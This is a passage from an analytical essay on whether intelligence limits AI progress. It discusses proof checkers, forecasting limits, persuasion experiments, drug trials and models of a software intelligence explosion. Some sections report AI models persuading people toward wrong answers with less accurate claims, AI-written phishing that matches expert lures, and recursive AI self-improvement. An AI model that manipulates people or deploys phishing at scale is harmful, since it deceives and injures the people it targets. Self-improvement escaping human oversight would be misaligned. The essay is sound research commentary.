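The objection is a fair complaint about what the companies reward, but it doesn't save the critique. Mathematicians pursued the proxy too, for 167 years, and would have been delighted to have the proof. Understanding can also follow quickly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had a paper ready within weeks of receiving Claude's algorithm, and wrote its main section so that non-experts could follow it. People could evidently understand the idea once they saw it, but hadn't found it themselves. If mathematicians can shorten the Riemann proof in the same way, as Alpöge expects,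 then the difficulty there was also mostly in finding it. If they can't, AI is ahead of people in a stronger sense. In either case, human readers' time and capacity are now scarce, which is again a shortage of brains.

### Work without a proof checker

The same models look much less impressive when nothing can confirm that an answer is right. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work in November 2026 and had people grade the results. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

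On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The test is small, and Epoch's staff had the advantage of knowing what Epoch likes. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. A proof checker would correct several of these faults, because it would show a model at once if its first attempt at a proof had failed. When a model writes a report, it gets no such signal and judges its own first draft to be good.

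This is the best evidence from 2026 for Chollet's side. Similar models do brilliantly with a strict checker and only moderately well without one, so part of their success in mathematics comes from their environment. But Epoch's employees also had no checker and did the same work better, so the environment isn't the only factor. They had better judgement about what makes research good, and judgement is a quality of the mind. The models could therefore still benefit from better brains, though not from more skill at finding proofs.

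Marcus therefore expects little to carry over to medicine or business, and compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, which changed little outside chess. But the systems of 2026 are more general than Deep Blue. It could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and found the 3SUM algorithm during a task about cryptography. Marcus is right, though, that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because its problems are stated exactly and nobody has to wait for new data or experiments.

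AI research lies somewhere in between. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI. That is plausible for making a program run faster or a model score higher, where a computer can measure the result. It is less plausible for deciding which experiments to run for a month on an expensive cluster, or whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. Those decisions resemble the work on which Epoch's models fell short.

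## Forecasting, persuasion and experiments

Much of what will decide next year's election hasn't happened yet, so someone predicting the winner lacks information they need, whereas a mathematician can already have everything a proof requires. In tasks like forecasting, the environment may limit how well anyone can do, however clever they are.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, meaning that nobody could improve on that figure with information available in time. One common way to score a forecast is by its squared error. This is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 0.7. That scores 0.09 when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and 0.49 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.21. For a true chance p and a forecast q, the formula is:

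expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is irreducible uncertainty, the error that remains however well anybody thinks. The second is the penalty for a poor forecast.

| Forecast | Irreducible part | Penalty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Someone who says 0.6 has already made three quarters of the possible improvement over someone who guesses 0.5. A superintelligence with perfect forecasts could add only the last quarter. On questions like this one, we would need about 340 independent events before we could expect its lead to stand out clearly from luck. For American presidential elections, which happen every four years, that would take more than 1,300 years.

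A forecaster can seem to have reached the limit of what can be predicted without being near it. Suppose that half of the events she calls 70% likely have a 90% chance of happening, and the other half have a 50% chance. About 70% of them happen, so her forecasts look perfectly calibrated, and her expected Brier score is 0.21. Someone who could tell the two kinds of event apart would get a better score, 0.17. A good human record therefore doesn't show that the remaining error can't be reduced.

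### Forecasting political events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already close to the irreducible error at both tasks, whereas people were far from the best possible play in chess.

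The Forecasting Research Institute has compared language models with people since 2024 in an ongoing contest called ForecastBench. The best human group is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. By October 2025, their average squared error, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. That is roughly the difference between getting 91% of answers right and getting 89% right, with matching confidence in each answer.

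A year earlier, members of the public had also forecast better than the models, but many models had since passed them. The models' error was falling by about 0.016 a year. The institute projected that if this continued, the models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

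These results fit the prediction, but GPT-4.5 is several generations behind the models of late 2026. Many ForecastBench questions were also about things like economic data and the weather, so it isn't a pure test of political forecasting. If superforecasters are close to the irreducible error, the models' improvement should level off around the superforecasters' accuracy. If the models keep improving well beyond that, the best human forecasters were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

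How much better a forecaster must be to count as "meaningfully" better depends on how often they can use the advantage. If a betting market puts the chance of an event at 0.6 when the true chance is 0.7, a ticket paying £1 costs 60p. Someone who knows the true chance and can make such bets repeatedly does best in the long run by staking a quarter of their money each time. Their money grows by 17% when they win and shrinks by 25% when they lose. After 100 bets, they typically have about nine times what they started with, although their advantage in squared error was only 0.01.

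In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can infer from humans' failure to "eat the stock market" that an AI couldn't do it either. A few humans have beaten the market by a wide margin. The mathematicians and physicists at Renaissance Technologies earned an average of about 66% a year before fees with their Medallion fund between 1988 and 2018. Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, reportedly told a friend that they were right on only 50.75% of their trades. The market also limited the fund's size. They kept it to roughly $10 billion because larger trades would have moved prices against them.

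### Persuading people against their own interest

In persuasion, the environmental limit would be people's stubbornness and good sense. In the largest experiment so far, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models trained with ten times as much computing moved opinions by only about 1.6 points more on a 100-point scale. Special training and instructions mattered more, and the most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, and the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive.

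This clearly shows diminishing returns to size. Even if computing grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the extra computing would add less than two points a year. People with firm opinions are also harder to persuade. Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her, while similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

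Neither of these experiments tested whether people would act against their own interest. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in 2025, with 1,242 people and a quiz that paid a bonus for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer each player towards a right or a wrong answer. Players went along with the model about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60%. Those who followed the model to wrong answers earned less as a result.

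This result is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the sums were small, the players often didn't know the answers anyway, and the human persuaders had no training. Fred Heiding and colleagues did use experts in a 2024 study of phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people into clicking a dangerous link. The researchers sent harmless imitations to 101 volunteers. When AI did all the work, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email.

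Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that tie. But a human expert has to research each target by hand, while a program can research a million people at once. A firm limit on how often a single attempt succeeds wouldn't limit the number of victims.

### When more reasoning stops helping

Heylighen makes a more general argument for such limits. Extra computing greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code or playing chess. But most real decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems or the weather, where extra reasoning has diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. For example, crime statistics may reveal roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could use them to predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on what everyone is feeling and doing.

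The crime example is convincing, but the weather, which is also on Heylighen's list, supports the argument less well. Better measurements do improve forecasts less and less, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they swamp the forecast. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. But people could still get more out of the information they already had. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast, a program that learned from about 40 years of weather records, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The makers of the European system had access to the same records.

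Even the estimated limit may be wrong. Meteorologists have long thought that nobody could forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim made small adjustments to the starting conditions they gave GraphCast, a related program, and got forecasts that stayed useful for more than 30 days. They had to know how the weather had turned out to find the right adjustments, so the method can't forecast future weather. Still, the result suggests that much of the error people had blamed on the atmosphere came from imperfect starting conditions.

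Heylighen also argues that an AI can't escape these limits by improving itself, since it can't learn about the world outside its data that way. New data require contact with the world, through people, robots, satellites and instruments. This is true of facts missing from the data, and a good reason to doubt that a machine could learn everything just by thinking. But a better thinker can also choose which measurements to make, and people would have strong reasons to make them for it.

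### Waiting for results

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Some are remote from practical work, such as the speed of light and theorems about what no computer can calculate, but others apply to almost any project. Experiments on living things or whole economies have to run in real time if nobody can simulate them precisely enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and every measurement has finite precision. These limits mean that no machine will be all-powerful, but Genewein and colleagues point out that the list doesn't settle whether any particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

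Yudkowsky calls the mistake of treating a limit's existence as reassurance "bounded, therefore harmless". In his example for MIRI, a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. The important thing about each limit is how far it lies from what people can do now, which varies greatly between tasks.

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows that faster thinking can save very little time when a project depends on experiments. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of the vaccine about two days later. About 30,000 volunteers then received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for some of them to catch the virus. By the final analysis, 196 had fallen ill, 185 of them in the placebo group. American regulators authorised the vaccine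 on 18 December. A superintelligence that designed it in one second would have saved about two days out of roughly 340.

But most drugs take far longer, an average of ten and a half years from the first human trial to approval in the United States. Moderna needed nine months, partly because the government paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked and the company overlapped stages that normally follow one another. So most of the usual delay came from money and organisation. This supports Chollet's view that surroundings can be the bottleneck, since people with the same brains went more than ten times faster once the funding and scheduling changed.

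Better thinking can also get more out of each experiment without making it any faster. Between 2011 and 2020, about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials won approval. If every drug chosen for trials won approval, the same number of trials would yield 12 times as many new drugs. Nobody could choose that well, because some failures depend on biology that only the trial reveals, but choosing drugs so that one in four won approval would still triple the yield. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar in research generally, since more capable systems may start from better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments.

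Organisations cause delays even where nothing physical holds up the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. One explanation is that coding is only part of the work of releasing software. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and sped up nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would mean that the rest of the work originally took about 64% of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough, because 180% was the largest increase the researchers found and more coding activity doesn't always mean more finished code.

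The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, checking that it does what customers want and getting colleagues to agree. Most of that is also thinking, which people still do at human speed. So the result is strong evidence of a bottleneck today, but weaker evidence that the bottleneck would remain if AI could do those jobs too.

### Is AI research short of thinking or of computing?

AI research is the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and Chollet claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in it. Yudkowsky guessed that AI research would go 50 times faster if researchers thought 1,000 times faster, but at most five times faster if computers ran 1,000 times faster. In his reply for MIRI, he assumed that the sped-up researchers would choose less ambitious experiments, which use less computing power, because waiting for a large one would take up so much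 of their thinking time.

Yudkowsky's guesses support Chollet more than they first appear to. If both the researchers and their computers ran 1,000 times faster, all AI research would go 1,000 times faster. But multiplying the two separate effects gives only 50 × 5 = 250. Speeding up both must therefore help more than the separate effects imply, so slowness in either one partly limits the gain from speeding up the other. On these figures, computing is a real bottleneck, though a less severe one than thinking.

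Some historical evidence suggests that thinking was scarce. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Patel describes an argument by Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of its central idea, attention. If he is right, they lacked an insight rather than hardware. But it is easier to see how to put the pieces together after somebody has done it.

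The companies' spending is more direct evidence. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Most of that went on research and development, and only a minority of the research computing went on the final training of models it released. OpenAI evidently thought experiments were worth a great deal. In 2026 it also began spending far more on AI thinking. Patel reports that the top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 a day of AI agents at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Some of that may be waste or enthusiasm, but researchers held up only by experiments would have little reason to pay for so much extra thinking.

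The same spending makes the two bottlenecks harder to separate. Unlike a human researcher, an AI researcher runs on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so a company that wants more AI thinking may have to run fewer experiments, and vice versa.

### How strong the feedback loop has to be

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems did all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In its model, the outcome depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles.

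If r is 2, each doubling of the software takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before. But the software is also doing the research, and it works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 0.7 times as long and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before and twice as long, so progress slows down.

The last column of the table follows from the same model if the first doubling takes a month, as Forethought assumes in its illustrations.

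| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 3 months |

For image recognition, past research suggests an r of about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought first estimates an r of 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole, then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, which may explain some of their progress. As the table shows, the lower range covers almost everything from a gentle slowdown to an explosion.

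Training time is the other obstacle. The largest systems train for months, and a new generation can't start work until its training ends. Forethought replies that researchers could use some of their gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, they could make a system ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time. Forethought therefore expects training to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, so progress could become extremely fast even if training times never shrank to zero.

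Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of computing won't slow an explosion until its late stages. It argues that thought can probably replace computing in AI research more easily than one input can replace another in most industries. Better researchers can spot flaws in an experiment before running it, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from it. Better thinking could plausibly replace some computing, but nobody knows how much.

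The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest kind of feedback loop, each improvement would therefore lead to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, the total gain would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25, so self-improvement would add a useful 25% without growing indefinitely.

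Naam still expects very rapid progress, and says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. One of his arguments, made in September, was that progress showed no sign of acceleration. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up to about twice its earlier rate, mostly thanks to AI. That weakens his argument but doesn't refute his estimate, because AI can double the pace of research once without starting an explosion if the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better.

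### Testing ideas on small models

Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, because researchers can check whether an idea works. Cindy Wu objects on the social network X that this takes for granted the hard part, which is turning a vague goal such as general intelligence into a score that a machine can't cheat on, and finding the data for it.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good ways to score models already exist. They include how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. The transformer's inventors built it for translation, and it also worked for images.

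Patel partly agrees with Wu about data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But most of the improvement in the data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Patel points out that this is ordinary work for AI researchers and doesn't require experts in other fields, so AI could take it over along with the rest of their work.

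The reply is convincing for early training, because researchers can measure exactly how well a model predicts text. It is less convincing for the judgement that Epoch AI's graders found lacking in recent models' research. Checking also takes much more time and computing power than it does in mathematics. A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under 28 minutes, while a full test of a new training method can occupy a data centre for months.

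Researchers avoid most of that computing by trying ideas on small models first. Forethought finds it encouraging that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But in late 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that experiments on small models can miss the most valuable ideas. An earlier estimate was that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to have come from the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the amount of computing. A researcher who thought 1,000 times faster but could run only small experiments might have tried the transformer, seen a modest improvement and moved on.
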